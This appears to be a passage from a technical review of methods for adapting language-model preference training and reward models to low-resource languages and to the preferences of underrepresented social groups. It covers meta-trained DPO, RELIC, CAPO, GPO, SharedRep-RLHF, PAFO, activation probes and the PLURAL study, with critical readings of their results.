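Preparing BLOOM took about 23 hours on a single high-end chip with either method, and adapting it took half an hour. One prepared model can be adapted to many languages, so the computing time per language could be low.

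### Does the advantage last with more data?

Lin and colleagues repeated the test with thousands of pairs in the target language. The table shows their win rates averaged across French, Catalan and Romanian.

| Model | Pairs in target language | DPO only | Joint training, then DPO | Meta-training, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 270M | 100 | 56.3% | 65.2% | 72.4% |
| Gemma 270M | 4,000 | 63.0% | 73.5% | 75.2% |
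| Gemma 270M | 40,000 | 64.1% | 72.0% | 79.4% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 100 | 53.3% | 56.7% | 59.5% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 8,000 | 61.2% | 61.3% | 65.5% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 40,000 | 66.9% | 71.5% | 69.0% |

For BLOOM, meta-training with 100 pairs came close to plain DPO with 8,000, but the prepared model had already learned from tens of thousands of pairs in other languages. With 40,000 pairs, joint training overtook meta-training in all three languages, by 2 to 3 points. Lin and colleagues expected meta-training's advantage to shrink once the pairs from the target language outnumbered those used for preparation.

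The results with more data come from single training runs and look noisy. In French, joint training was 8 points worse than plain DPO at 8,000 pairs and 6 points better at 40,000. Still, the larger model is more relevant to current practice, and meta-training helped it most when data was scarce. A developer with 40,000 pairs would have little reason to use meta-training.

### Does it matter which languages come first?

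Lin and colleagues tested whether preparation works better in related languages by preparing BLOOM on three groups of four languages and adapting it to French each time. One group was Romance, another was Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi, and the third was Chinese, Bengali, Malayalam and Kannada. The win rates were too close to distinguish the groups, though the one with Vietnamese and Arabic had the highest average. Reducing the Romance group to Romanian and Catalan made only a small difference.

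This is encouraging for languages without well-resourced relatives, but French is an easy test because it is a high-resource language that BLOOM already covers. The model may have needed help with following instructions rather than with French. The results for Gemma are a little more informative, because preparation in Romance languages helped in Arabic, Indonesian and Kannada. But only Malayalam and Kannada are low-resource under the dataset's classification, which is based on each language's share of web text, and the 7-billion-parameter model has no 100-pair results in either.

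### Whose preferences did the models learn?

The preference pairs come from a dataset that Lai, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built for *Okapi*, a set of models in 26 languages. They started with 158,000 English instructions, nearly all written by an OpenAI model, and had ChatGPT translate them. A language model then wrote four answers to each instruction in the target language. ChatGPT translated the instruction and answers into English and ranked the answers by correctness, coherence and naturalness.

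No native speaker chose between the answers at any stage. The procedure also judges naturalness poorly, because ChatGPT can turn a clumsy Kannada answer into fluent English before ranking it. The pairs probably contain useful information about whether an answer is correct and responds to the instruction. But they can't show whether Kannada speakers' preferences differ from ChatGPT's rankings of the English translations.

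The judge has the same limitation, because Lin and colleagues trained it on the full preference dataset, whose rankings also come from ChatGPT. A win rate of 78% in Kannada therefore shows agreement with ChatGPT's rankings, but it doesn't show whether Kannada speakers would agree.

The original models were also easy to beat. In one published example, a Romanian user asks for three marketing strategies, and the original Gemma replies in English without offering any. The version with meta-training and 100 pairs stays mostly in Romanian and makes some relevant suggestions, but it repeats itself and uses malformed phrases. Training clearly helped, but a Romanian speaker might still find the answer unusable.

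BLOOM dates from 2022 and is far behind current models. It scored about 28% on a French version of a standard multiple-choice test, both before and after adaptation. Guessing would give 25%. Even without replay (mixing old data back into training), its scores on this test and a French arithmetic test stayed within 0.6 points of the original model's. But with scores this low, the model had little knowledge to forget. A modern model that already follows instructions in Romanian would probably gain less from this kind of preparation.

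A second dataset used in the study has similar problems. It consists of preference pairs released by Intel and translated into seven languages (aari1995, 2024). A commenter on the Hugging Face announcement called the German translation "fairly bad". Lin and colleagues warn that their method may pass on biases and safety standards from high-resource languages and does not guarantee culturally appropriate behaviour.

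### Guiding a reward model with examples

*RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) leaves the reward model's weights unchanged and includes examples in its input before it scores an answer. The paper tests this in Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia, four Indian languages in which existing reward models do badly. When a user asked in Bodo how to hotwire a car, one reward model scored the unsafe answer higher (−2.45) than the safe one (−3.64), although it ranked the English versions correctly.

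Each example in RELIC is a worked comparison, made up of a good answer and a bad one from a related high-resource language, with labels showing which is which. The reward model's score becomes

r( [e₁, …, e_K, x], y )

where e₁ to e_K are the comparisons placed before the prompt x, and y is the answer. Choosing comparisons at random doesn't work, so the method trains a retriever, a small separate model that selects them. For each labelled answer in Bodo, the retriever collects 25 good and 25 bad answers from the related language, which can form 625 comparisons. The reward model then scores the Bodo answer with each comparison in front of it. If the Bodo answer is good, the best comparison is the one that raises its score most, and if it is bad, the one that lowers its score most. Training teaches the retriever to put that comparison first.

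The table shows how often two reward models ranked a pair of answers correctly, averaged over both models and three datasets. EPR is an earlier method that trains a retriever to find relevant examples without using this contrast between good and bad.

| Language | No examples | Random examples | EPR | RELIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodo | 52.6% | 52.4% | 57.1% | 63.5% |
| Santali | 52.0% | 51.0% | 53.9% | 64.9% |
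| Manipuri | 51.2% | 51.2% | 54.7% | 62.8% |
| Odia | 54.9% | 52.3% | 61.0% | 68.7% |

Without examples, the reward models were barely better than random guessing. RELIC had the highest accuracy in all 24 combinations of language, dataset and reward model. Its gains in Bodo ranged from 6 to 15 points. Ghosal and colleagues highlight a 12.81-point gain on WebGPT, a dataset of answers to questions, where the smaller reward model's accuracy rose from 54.6% to 67.4%. Each combination had 700 test pairs, so gains of this size are not due to chance.

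It is less clear that the reward model has become better at judging Bodo answers. The retriever takes the answer being scored as input and selects different comparisons for each of the two answers. Because it was trained on labelled Bodo answers, it could detect one that looks bad and select comparisons that lower its score, in which case the retriever would be doing part of the judging. Using the same comparisons for both answers would test this, as would training a simple classifier on the same labels, but Ghosal and colleagues report neither.

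They also did not use the reward model to train a language model. Accuracy of about 65% may be enough to be useful, since Wu and colleagues improved summaries with a Vietnamese reward model that was hardly better than guessing. The test data consists of English preference datasets that the researchers translated by machine and checked by hand, so, as with *Okapi*, it contains no preferences from speakers of the target languages.

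### Preferences from corrected translations

Corrected machine translations are another source of pairs, and these do contain human judgements about the target language. In *CAPO*, Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025) treat a person's corrected translation as the preferred answer and the raw machine translation as the rejected one. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 800 such pairs, 100 for translation from English into each of eight languages.

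Their loss drops the reference model from DPO and adds a ratio:

L = −log σ( β[log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)] + c · log π(y_w|x) / log π(y_l|x) )

The weight c was 2. The ratio is meant to emphasise pairs in which the model clearly favours the preferred answer, but because log-probabilities are negative, the printed formula does the opposite. The ratio is 0.8 if the preferred answer has a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −50, but 1.25 if the values are reversed and the model favours the wrong answer. The weighted ratio also adds roughly 2 to the expression inside σ, which makes the loss lower than DPO's from the start and weakens each update. CAPO may therefore work by training more gently rather than for the reason its creators give.

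GPT-4 Turbo judged the models on a test of general conversation in seven languages. The average score out of 10 was 7.03 for the original Llama, 7.09 after DPO and 7.40 after CAPO. Scores also rose by 0.3 to 0.4 in French, Spanish and Japanese, which were not among the training languages, but fell from 7.43 to 7.07 in German, which was. The results for individual languages are uncertain because each had only 80 examples. The overall gain is modest, as one would expect when training on pairs that mostly help a model avoid translation errors.

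### What each method needs from the target language

| Method | Labelled data in the target language | Data from other languages | What training changes | Where the preferences came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-trained DPO | 100 preference pairs | 12,000 pairs in each of four languages | The language model | ChatGPT |
| RELIC | 1,000 answers marked good or bad | 5,000 labelled answers in each related language | The retriever only | Translated English datasets |
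| CAPO | 100 corrected translations | 100 in each of seven other languages | The language model | People correcting translations |

RELIC needs ten times as many labelled examples as meta-trained DPO, even though it leaves the reward model unchanged. But each label is easier to collect, because a person only has to judge whether one answer is good, and existing collections of rated answers may already contain such labels. RELIC also requires a related high-resource language. Meta-training apparently works without one, but it requires access to the language model's weights, and the model must already write the target language reasonably well.

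The two methods could also work together, with RELIC ranking new answers in Bodo and meta-trained DPO learning from the rankings. That would reduce the work for native speakers, but the language model would also learn any mistakes or foreign preferences in RELIC's rankings.

Neither method depends on synthetic or translated labels, so researchers could test both with native preference data. The 12,890 preferences that Sainz and colleagues collected from Basque speakers would be enough. Researchers could adapt one copy of a prepared model with 100 of these preferences and another with 100 pairs ranked by ChatGPT, then compare how well each copy predicts the remaining Basque preferences. If the copy adapted with native preferences did no better, cheap synthetic pairs would be adequate for general use. If it did much better, even 100 judgements from native speakers would be worth collecting.

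## Can a social group's preferences be learned from a few examples?

A few dozen to a few hundred examples can be enough to predict a group's preferences if the group cares about the same qualities as other people but weighs them differently. The methods learn those qualities from everyone's data, then estimate only the weight the new group gives each one. Most of the evidence comes from simulated groups or survey questions. None of the main studies asked members of a minority whether they preferred the adapted model's answers.

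### Two weights instead of a whole reward model

Suppose people judge answers by only two features, positivity and brevity, and a reward model already computes both. Each group's reward is then

r(x, y) = w₁ · positivity(x, y) + w₂ · brevity(x, y)

The majority's weights are 1.5 for positivity and 0.5 for brevity, and the minority's are 0.5 and 1.5. A short, blunt answer is 1 lower in positivity and 1 higher in brevity than a longer, warmer one. For the majority, the blunt answer's reward advantage is −1.5 + 0.5 = −1, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the majority prefers it 27% of the time. For the minority, the advantage is −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, and the model predicts 73%.

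The groups disagree about which answer is better, but their reward models differ in only two numbers, which take little data to learn. After 30 comparisons of pairs like this one, the estimated advantage would have a standard error of about 0.4, small enough to distinguish +1 from −1.

However, these pairs show only the difference between the two weights, because every gain in brevity comes with an equal loss of positivity. Learning each weight separately requires even a small sample to include pairs that differ in other ways, such as a pair in which one answer is both more positive and shorter than the other.

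In practice, developers aren't given a list of features. The methods differ mainly in where the features come from and what they require from the new group.

### Predicting a group's survey answers

An early version of the idea came in October 2023 from Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*. Their method, GPO, uses a language model to turn each survey question and possible answer into a list of numbers, x. A separate transformer then receives a group's results on some questions, where y is the share of the group choosing each answer, and predicts y for the rest. Training repeats this exercise across many groups and maximises

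Σ log p( yᵢ | xᵢ, the group's known results ), summed over the answers to predict

The transformer adapts to a new group using only that group's examples. This is meta-learning, as in the work on new languages, except that the examples are given as input and the model's weights stay fixed.

Zhao and colleagues tested GPO on 22 US demographic groups and 14 countries, using 15 or 20 examples from each new group. It predicted the real results more closely than every other method tested, beating the next best by an average of 7.1% for the US groups and 8.4% for the countries. The language model predicted less accurately with the same examples in its prompt than with no examples. A separate reward model trained on them also did poorly, probably because it overfitted. The examples were therefore much more useful to a model that had already learned how groups tend to differ.

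The number of examples is a little misleading, because each one is a whole group's split of opinion on a question, which takes a survey to measure. Fifteen examples may therefore summarise thousands of individual answers. The US groups also overlap. Each respondent has an income, a race and a sex, so the same person's answers can count towards both a training group and a supposedly new one. Neither problem affects a further test on individuals, where GPO also outperformed the other methods with 12 answers from each person. But all the tests used multiple-choice questions in English, and answering those is a fairly different task from choosing between two chatbot answers.

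GPO did much worse in a June 2026 comparison on simulated preferences between chatbot answers. *PAFO* reports that GPO correctly predicted 88.8% of majority users' choices but only 34.0% of minority users' choices. Random guessing would get 50%, so GPO was often applying the majority's preferences to people who did not share them. One possible reason is that GPO's original training sampled every group equally often, whereas minority tastes were rare among the users in this test.

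### How many people, and how many judgements from each?

The two-feature example corresponds closely to a method from Google DeepMind. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, write the reward for person h as

r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y)

Here φ is a list of features shared by everyone, and w_h is person h's list of weights. Training fits both φ and w_h to preference pairs labelled with anonymous rater IDs. For a new person, the developer freezes φ and fits only w_h, using logistic regression. Like few-shot preference optimization (FSPO) and other personalisation methods, this one is for individuals, but a developer could treat a group as one person if its members mostly agree.

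Barreto and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a model's average loss on the training data can differ from its average loss across the whole population. With probability 1 − δ, the difference is at most

(1/3m) · [ g + √( g² + 18gm · (V_within/n + V_between) ) ], where g = ln(2/δ)

Each of m raters judges n pairs. V_within measures how much the loss varies between one person's judgements, and V_between measures how much the average loss varies between people. Collecting more judgements from the same raters shrinks only the V_within term, so some error remains even if n is infinite.

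The table shows what this means for a small project with a loss between 0 and 1, V_within of 0.04 and V_between of 0.01, at 95% confidence. The variances are made up, but the pattern holds whenever people differ noticeably.

| Raters | Judgements from each | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 0.106 |
| 30 | Unlimited | 0.105 |
| 300 | 10 | 0.023 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.012 |

Three of the rows use 3,000 judgements in total. Spreading them over 300 people cuts the bound by more than three quarters, while collecting any number of extra judgements from the original 30 barely changes it. Collecting only one judgement per person would be unwise for this method, because it would leave too little data to estimate any rater's weights. But a project with the budget for a few hundred pairs from an underrepresented group should probably recruit as many members as it can.

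To test the method, Barreto and colleagues simulated people who each liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs. The reward model, built on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, learned useful features on its own and then adapted to 500 new simulated people. With 10 examples per person, it predicted about 70% of choices correctly. About 30 examples were enough for good predictions, and more helped only slightly.

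Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model, trained without rater IDs, did not improve it. The two-feature example suggests why. If pooled training had kept only the sum of positivity and brevity, the blunt answer and the warm one would get the same score whatever weight that sum was given. A developer who has only a pooled reward model may therefore be unable to adapt it by refitting only the last layer, because the model has lost the features on which people disagree.

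GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given 10 examples in their prompts, predicted choices no better than chance. Both models are old, and a preference for adverbs is unusual, so this result may not apply to current models and more natural preferences.

A more realistic test replaced people with existing reward models trained on human preferences. The researchers kept only pairs of responses on which at least three reward models disagreed with the majority. They trained their method on all but one of the reward models, then adapted it to the remaining one with 50 examples. It matched or beat the non-adaptive reward model in most cases. This is encouraging, but the reward models standing in for people were trained on pooled preferences, so they probably differ from each other less than people do.

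### When the minority is 1% of the data

The same idea can help a group that is already in the preference data but has contributed very little. MaxMin-RLHF, described earlier, works poorly in this case because it fits a separate reward model to each group. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated MaxMin-RLHF's film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. The minority's scores fell as its share of the data shrank, and MaxMin-RLHF brought them close to the majority's only when that share reached about 20%.

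Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, gives group u the reward

r_u(x, y) = φ(x, y) · B w_u

Here φ is a long list of numbers from a fixed language model. The matrix B, learned from everyone's comparisons, condenses φ into K traits, and w_u contains the group's weight on each trait. K was 2 for film reviews and 16 for maths problems, so few numbers have to be estimated for a small group. The weights can't be negative, so a group that dislikes something others like needs an extra trait for its opposite. The language model is then trained as in MaxMin-RLHF.

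Mukherjee and colleagues offer a proof that each group's estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the size of the whole dataset. For MaxMin-RLHF, the bound depends on the group's own data, so it would be about ten times as large for a group with 1% of the comparisons. But Mukherjee and colleagues' result can't be right as stated, because it would also apply to a group that had supplied no comparisons, whose weights could be anything. The proof bounds an average over all the data, then uses that average as the error for every group. A safer conclusion is that B improves with everyone's data, while estimating w_u still requires the group's own data, but less of it.

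The experiments simulated a majority and a minority group. For film reviews, the majority wanted brevity, while the minority gave 70% weight to positivity and 30% to brevity. For maths problems, both groups gave 20% weight to a correct answer. Beyond that, the majority wanted short solutions and the minority wanted detailed, step-by-step explanations. The table shows the minority's average score. Training on the groups' true rewards gave the minority 0.808 for reviews and 0.415 for maths.

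| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Maths, MaxMin-RLHF | Maths, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

SharedRep-RLHF helped the minority at every minority share tested in the review task. In maths it helped only when the minority share was 10% or less, perhaps because a group with more data and little in common with the majority does better with its own reward model. The maths results are also erratic. MaxMin-RLHF scored lower with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, although more data should have helped. The study's headline gain of 20 points in win rate comes from that unusually weak 5% result.

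A third test used 10,000 chat prompts, so a 1% minority had about 100 comparisons. The minority cared only about helpfulness, while the majority gave most weight to harmlessness. Compared with MaxMin-RLHF, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but substantially lowered the majority's, from −0.119 to −0.329.

In all three tests, the minority's comparisons were available while the reward model was learning B. Mukherjee and colleagues did not try adding the group afterwards with B fixed, as a project adapting an existing model would have to do.

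### What specialising costs everyone else

A simpler option is to continue training a pooled reward model on the minority's preference pairs. *PAFO* reports how this affects both groups, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and two sets of simulated users.

The first set, Personal-LLM, has 100 users with 20 training pairs each. Almost every user copies the scores of one of ten existing reward models. The minority is the 15 users whose choices the others shared least, with 300 pairs in total. In the other set, DSP, 500 users each prefer one of five writing styles, and three of the styles have only 5% of the users each. The table shows how often each reward model predicted the users' choices.

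| Training | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's data | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Everyone's, then the minority's only | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| Extra weight on minority pairs | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

In Personal-LLM, continued training on 300 pairs raised accuracy for the minority by 16 points and lowered it for the majority by 15. In DSP, accuracy for the majority fell by 29 points, to no better than guessing. The majority's loss may not matter to a developer building a separate model for the minority, but it matters a great deal if one model has to serve everyone.

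PAFO tries to combine the specialised reward models into one. For each training pair, the specialist for that user's group calculates the reward margin m_T between the preferred and rejected answers. A single student model, whose own margin is m_S, then minimises

α · (preference loss) + (1 − α) · CE( σ(m_T), σ(m_S) )

CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the student's predicted probability matches the specialist's. The developer needs group labels only during training, because the student receives the user's ID and some past choices.

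The combined model kept about a third of the specialists' improvement for the minority, with no loss for the majority. Giving minority pairs more weight did nearly as well. On Personal-LLM, the two methods' minority accuracy differed by 5 of the 300 test pairs. PAFO had a clearer advantage on DSP, where the majority lost 2 points under the extra weighting. All the test users had also appeared in training, so the results don't show whether PAFO would work for new members of the same group.

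### Turning 500 labels into 50,000

All these methods learn their shared features from other people's judgements. In August 2026, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, proposed taking them from a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect up to 500 preference pairs from the group.
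2. Run each prompt and answer through the model and record its activations, h, at the last token in a few middle layers. Fit a linear probe, σ(W · h + b), that predicts whether an answer is a preferred one.
3. Apply the probe to as many as 50,000 unlabelled pairs, marking the answer with the higher score as preferred.
4. Train the language model on these pairs with DPO or a similar method.

The weights W play the same role as the two weights in the opening example, but there are thousands of them. 500 pairs are enough to learn them only if the activations already separate good answers from bad ones fairly cleanly.

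Galatolo and Beloucif compared the average activations for preferred and rejected answers. The averages differed even in models with no preference training, and on three standard preference datasets, alignment widened the gap by up to 40%. On PRISM, with participants grouped by age and location, the pretrained model also showed a gap, but it shrank or disappeared after standard alignment. The researchers conclude that alignment "erases" preferences unlike those it was based on, which would make aligned models poor judges for underrepresented groups.

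The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. A probe can work well even when the averages are close together, and on the standard datasets alignment usually changed the probe's accuracy by less than 3 points. Galatolo and Beloucif don't report how alignment changed the probe's accuracy on PRISM, so the information may still be present in a less visible form. Their result is still a good reason to try fitting the probe to a pretrained model as well as an aligned one.

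They also asked models to judge the answers directly. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, scored between 48% and 50% on all three standard datasets, while the probe scored about 60% on two of them and over 75% on the third, Nectar. Larger models often judged better than the probe. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 85% on Nectar, compared with 78% for a probe on its activations. Because these datasets contain mainstream preferences, the test shows that small models are bad judges in general but doesn't show that larger ones misjudge minority preferences.

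### Do the extra labels improve the language model?

The main training experiments used the same standard datasets, with another language model as judge. With 500 labelled pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using the probe to label 50,000 more pairs usually worked better than training on the 500 directly. With the probe, the largest model, which has 14 billion parameters, won 47% of comparisons and lost 29%. The smallest model did slightly worse with the probe. For most models, training directly on real labels became better than using the probe once there were between 1,000 and 2,500 real labels.

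A rough calculation makes that range plausible. The probe was right about 60% of the time on this dataset. If its mistakes were random, 50,000 of its labels would hold about as much information as

(2 × 0.6 − 1)² × 50,000 = 2,000 real labels

A probe's mistakes are systematic. If it scores long answers too highly, for example, it will do so thousands of times, and the language model will learn to write long answers.

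With DPO, models trained on the probe's labels beat models trained on random labels in 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, but always lost to models trained on the full set of real labels. The researchers recommend IPO, a variant of DPO meant to overfit less, because it often let the probe's labels match or beat the real ones. But with IPO, random labels beat the probe's in 12 of the 15 combinations. Perhaps IPO was damaging the models at these settings, and random labels did the least harm because their effects cancelled out. If so, the good results with IPO are weak evidence about the probe.

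Only one training experiment concerned an underrepresented group. Galatolo and Beloucif fitted a probe to 500 pairs from PRISM participants in Africa aged 18 to 24, then used it to label all of PRISM's roughly 27,000 pairs. For comparison, they trained other models directly on every labelled pair from that group. They scored each model with a numerical measure of how similar the text of its answers was to answers the group had preferred.

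The probe did better in six of eight combinations of model and training method, although the study's text gives the number as seven. Results ranged from 3% worse to 29% better. The probe did slightly worse in both combinations that used the DPO training method, and the 29% gain came with IPO. Gains with CPO and KTO were between 5% and 12%.

A new answer's similarity to one that a person preferred is a weak measure of whether that person would like it. The probe-trained models also learned from thousands of PRISM answers that the comparison models never saw, so they may have picked up PRISM's general style. Fitting a second probe to 500 pairs from other participants would help to settle this. If the second probe did as well for young Africans, that would show that the first had learned what most people like.

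The sample probably had few people as well as few pairs. PRISM has about 18 pairs per participant, so 500 pairs would come from fewer than 30 people. The bound from Barreto and colleagues suggests that this is too few to represent young people across a continent, even with perfect labels.

### Missing features and divided groups

Learning a few weights on shared features can't work if the group cares about something those features don't capture. Suppose members of a group want advice to show respect for elders, and they choose the more respectful of two otherwise equal answers 88% of the time. A reward model whose only features are positivity and brevity will give both answers the same score, whatever its weights and however many examples it learns from.

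The model may also appear to be learning the group's preferences when it isn't. If respectful answers tend to be longer, the group's examples will lower the model's weight on brevity. Its predictions will improve on similar pairs, but it will then score long answers of every kind higher, including rude ones. Holding back some pairs in which the more respectful answer is shorter would test for this. Another test is to compare the model's accuracy with how often members repeat their own choices. If accuracy levels off far below that rate as examples accumulate, the shared features probably leave out something that matters to the group.

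Groups can also disagree internally. If half the members have weights (1.5, 0.5) and half have (0.5, 1.5), the group splits evenly between the blunt answer and the warm one. But 88% of each half would choose an answer that is both 1 warmer and 1 shorter than its rival. The weights that best fit both results are (1, 1), which no member has. The adapted model would get the easy comparison right but assign equal probability to the two answers that divide the group. Such divisions are common enough to worry about, since Ali and colleagues found only modest agreement on toxicity within demographic groups.

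Galatolo and Beloucif warn that if the labels come from a community's more accessible or vocal members, the probe will spread those members' preferences across the whole training set. The probe can also exaggerate these preferences. If all 500 labels came from the half that prefers the warm answer 73% of the time, an accurate probe would mark the warm answer as preferred in every such pair, because it always picks the answer with the higher score. As a result, the other half's favourite would always be marked as rejected. Recording which member made each judgement takes almost no effort, and it would let the developer look for a split like this before generating thousands of labels.

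## What bias from the majority remains after adaptation?

Adaptation usually moves a model closer to the new group's values, but a large gap remains. In one large study, models adapted to each of five countries moved closer to that country's values, but they differed from one another only 18% as much as the countries do. Some of the remaining bias comes from the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to a reference model biased towards the majority. The rest comes from values the model acquired in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, which common preference datasets hardly change. Preference pairs that directly contrast those values can change them much more, but the evidence for this comes from thousands of synthetic pairs.

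### Why the old preference survives

The 80/20 example earlier ended with a model that favoured answer A by 187 to 1. Suppose a developer takes that model as the reference model and adapts it to a new group whose members choose B 90% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, B has a reward advantage of ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 = 2.20, and the exact solution gives

π(B)/π(A) = (1/187) × 9^(1/β)

The first factor is the reference model's preference and the second is the new group's.

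| β | Odds of B to A | Share of responses giving B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 8.1 | 89% |
| 0.2 | 316 | 99.7% |

With β at 1, a group that prefers B nine times out of ten gets it in about one of every 20 responses. B becomes the more common answer only when β falls below 0.42. A value near 0.3 roughly matches the group's 90% preference for B, but only on this prompt. If the reference model were neutral on another prompt, the same β would produce B 99.9% of the time. No single β matches the group's preference on both prompts, and a developer rarely knows how biased the reference model is on each one.

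*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes training with this penalty as a form of Bayesian inference in which the starting model determines the prior. In the example, the prior is 187 to 1 for A, the evidence is 9 to 1 for B, and the evidence counts 1/β times. Xiao and colleagues point out that if an answer's prior is zero, meaning the reference model never gives it, the trained model won't give it either, and that replacing KL with another measure from the same family doesn't help. Real models rarely give an answer zero probability, but according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical review, the reward implied by DPO is already poorly calibrated for answers the reference model seldom gives. Those probably include many that only an underrepresented group would favour.

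Lowering β removes the bias in the example, but it also weakens the protection for everything else the model learned, including general abilities and safety behaviour. Small samples add a risk of overfitting. Most preference datasets contain one judgement per pair, so each pair looks unanimous, and DPO can keep lowering its loss by pushing the probabilities of the two answers further apart. Even if ten members of the group judged the same pair, there would be a 35% chance that all ten chose B, and the model that best fit the data would then never produce A.

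A low β may also leave some bias in place if training is short. With β at 0.1, the exact solution raises the log-odds of B by 22, and B overtakes A after a rise of 5.2. A run that stopped before that point, which is just under a quarter of the full rise, would still leave A ahead.

Real models probably start with a milder bias than 187 to 1 on most questions. *Location Not Found* (2026) asked 32 models open-ended questions whose answers vary by country. American answers made up 26% of the correct answers in the data but 50% of what the models produced. The excess ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 percentage points for Grok 4. These questions test which country a model assumes, which is simpler than testing its values. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared the values of eight models with those of six countries and found that five of the models were closest to the United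 States.

### What PLURAL changed

PLURAL, which Agarwal and colleagues published in July 2026, is the fullest test of how far preference training can move a model towards a country's values. They started with the Integrated Values Survey, which has 156,658 respondents in 92 countries. They kept the 41 groups of questions about how people ought to live and dropped those about facts or personal habits, such as whether elections are fair or how often someone attends a religious service. They then sampled 100 people from each of 20 countries to match each country's population by sex, age and education.

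A language model then turned each person's survey answers into preference pairs in two steps:

1. It read the person's demographic profile and answers to one group of questions, then wrote five everyday dilemmas. Each had a short answer that fitted the person's values and another that argued for a contrasting position.
2. It expanded both answers into the kind of advice a chatbot would give, without changing their positions.

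For example, a survey answer about family and work might become a question from a parent choosing between a promotion and caring for relatives. The researchers checked 50 pairs by hand and found that 98% reflected the survey answers. All the pairs are in English, so the study tests values separately from language.

Agarwal and colleagues used DPO with β at 0.1 to train a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They trained each version on 17,400 to 18,900 synthetic pairs, far more than small-sample adaptation would use. Error is again the average distance from a country's GLOBE profile on a seven-point scale. Training cut it by 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India, with the other three countries in between. Telling the original model the user's country cut it by 1.4% to 6.3%.

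The researchers also ran a test on India with less data. For comparison, they generated pairs from fictional Indian personas in the PersonaHub collection, without any survey answers.

| Training data for India | Error | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | – |
| 5,000 pairs from fictional personas | 1.213 | −7.0% |
| 5,000 PLURAL pairs | 1.069 | −18.1% |
| All PLURAL pairs for India | 0.943 | −27.7% |

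Training on about a quarter of the pairs produced two-thirds of the improvement, so a smaller sample might still be useful, but the study did not test one of a few hundred pairs. Results for other models were weaker. With two Qwen models adapted to Brazil, the error fell by only 6% to 7%, perhaps because the researchers kept the training settings they had used for Llama.

Human evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan also noticed the change. They compared answers from the original and adapted models and judged which was more typical of values in their country. They chose the adapted model with probability 0.66 overall, 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, where the result was not statistically significant. The comparison used the 36 prompts on which the two models' automatic scores differed most, so the difference would be less noticeable in ordinary use. The evaluators also said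 which answer better matched their own values, but the paper does not report those choices, so it is unclear whether users in these countries would prefer the adapted model's answers.

### How much of the difference between countries was left?

Although each model moved towards its target country, the five models stayed close together. On the GLOBE scale, the countries' profiles are 0.494 apart on average, but the models adapted with DPO were only 0.089 apart, so they kept about 18% of the real variation between countries. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers kept 23% after one pass through the data and 30% after two. The PLURAL pairs must therefore contain more information about national differences than DPO extracted in this experiment. The spread alone doesn't show whether the fine-tuned models were also closer to their own countries.

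These figures suggest that much of the improvement was not specific to any country. If the Brazilian model differed from the Indian one by the average of 0.089, its error for India would be at most 0.943 + 0.089 = 1.03, still 21% lower than the original model's. Training on Brazilian values would then have produced most of the Indian model's gain. All five models may have moved away from a Western default, or they may have learned to give more decisive advice, which the judge then scored differently. Style is unlikely to explain everything, because training on the fictional personas used the same two steps and helped much less. PLURAL also covers the United States and Germany, so a better check would be to adapt a model to American values and measure its error for India. If that error were almost as low as the Indian model's, little of the gain would be due to Indian values.

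It is also unclear how much of the remaining error is majority bias. Even after adaptation, the Indian model was 0.943 from India's profile, almost twice the average distance between pairs of countries. But some of that distance may reflect a difference in method, since the country scores come from a survey of managers and the model scores come from a judge reading advice. Error fell on average for seven of the nine dimensions, hardly changed for gender egalitarianism, and rose for humane orientation, which concerns kindness and generosity. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that safety training may keep models from matching some countries' views on gender, since matching them could mean endorsing unequal rights to work. If so, the remaining error on gender egalitarianism reflects a norm that developers may have chosen deliberately.

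*Aligned but Flattened* (2026) found the same pattern more widely. Fine-tuning six models on World Values Survey data brought their responses closer to human ones but sharply reduced the variety of their behaviour. How closely a model matches a national average is therefore a poor guide to whether adaptation has preserved the differences between groups.

### Do common preference datasets change a model's values?

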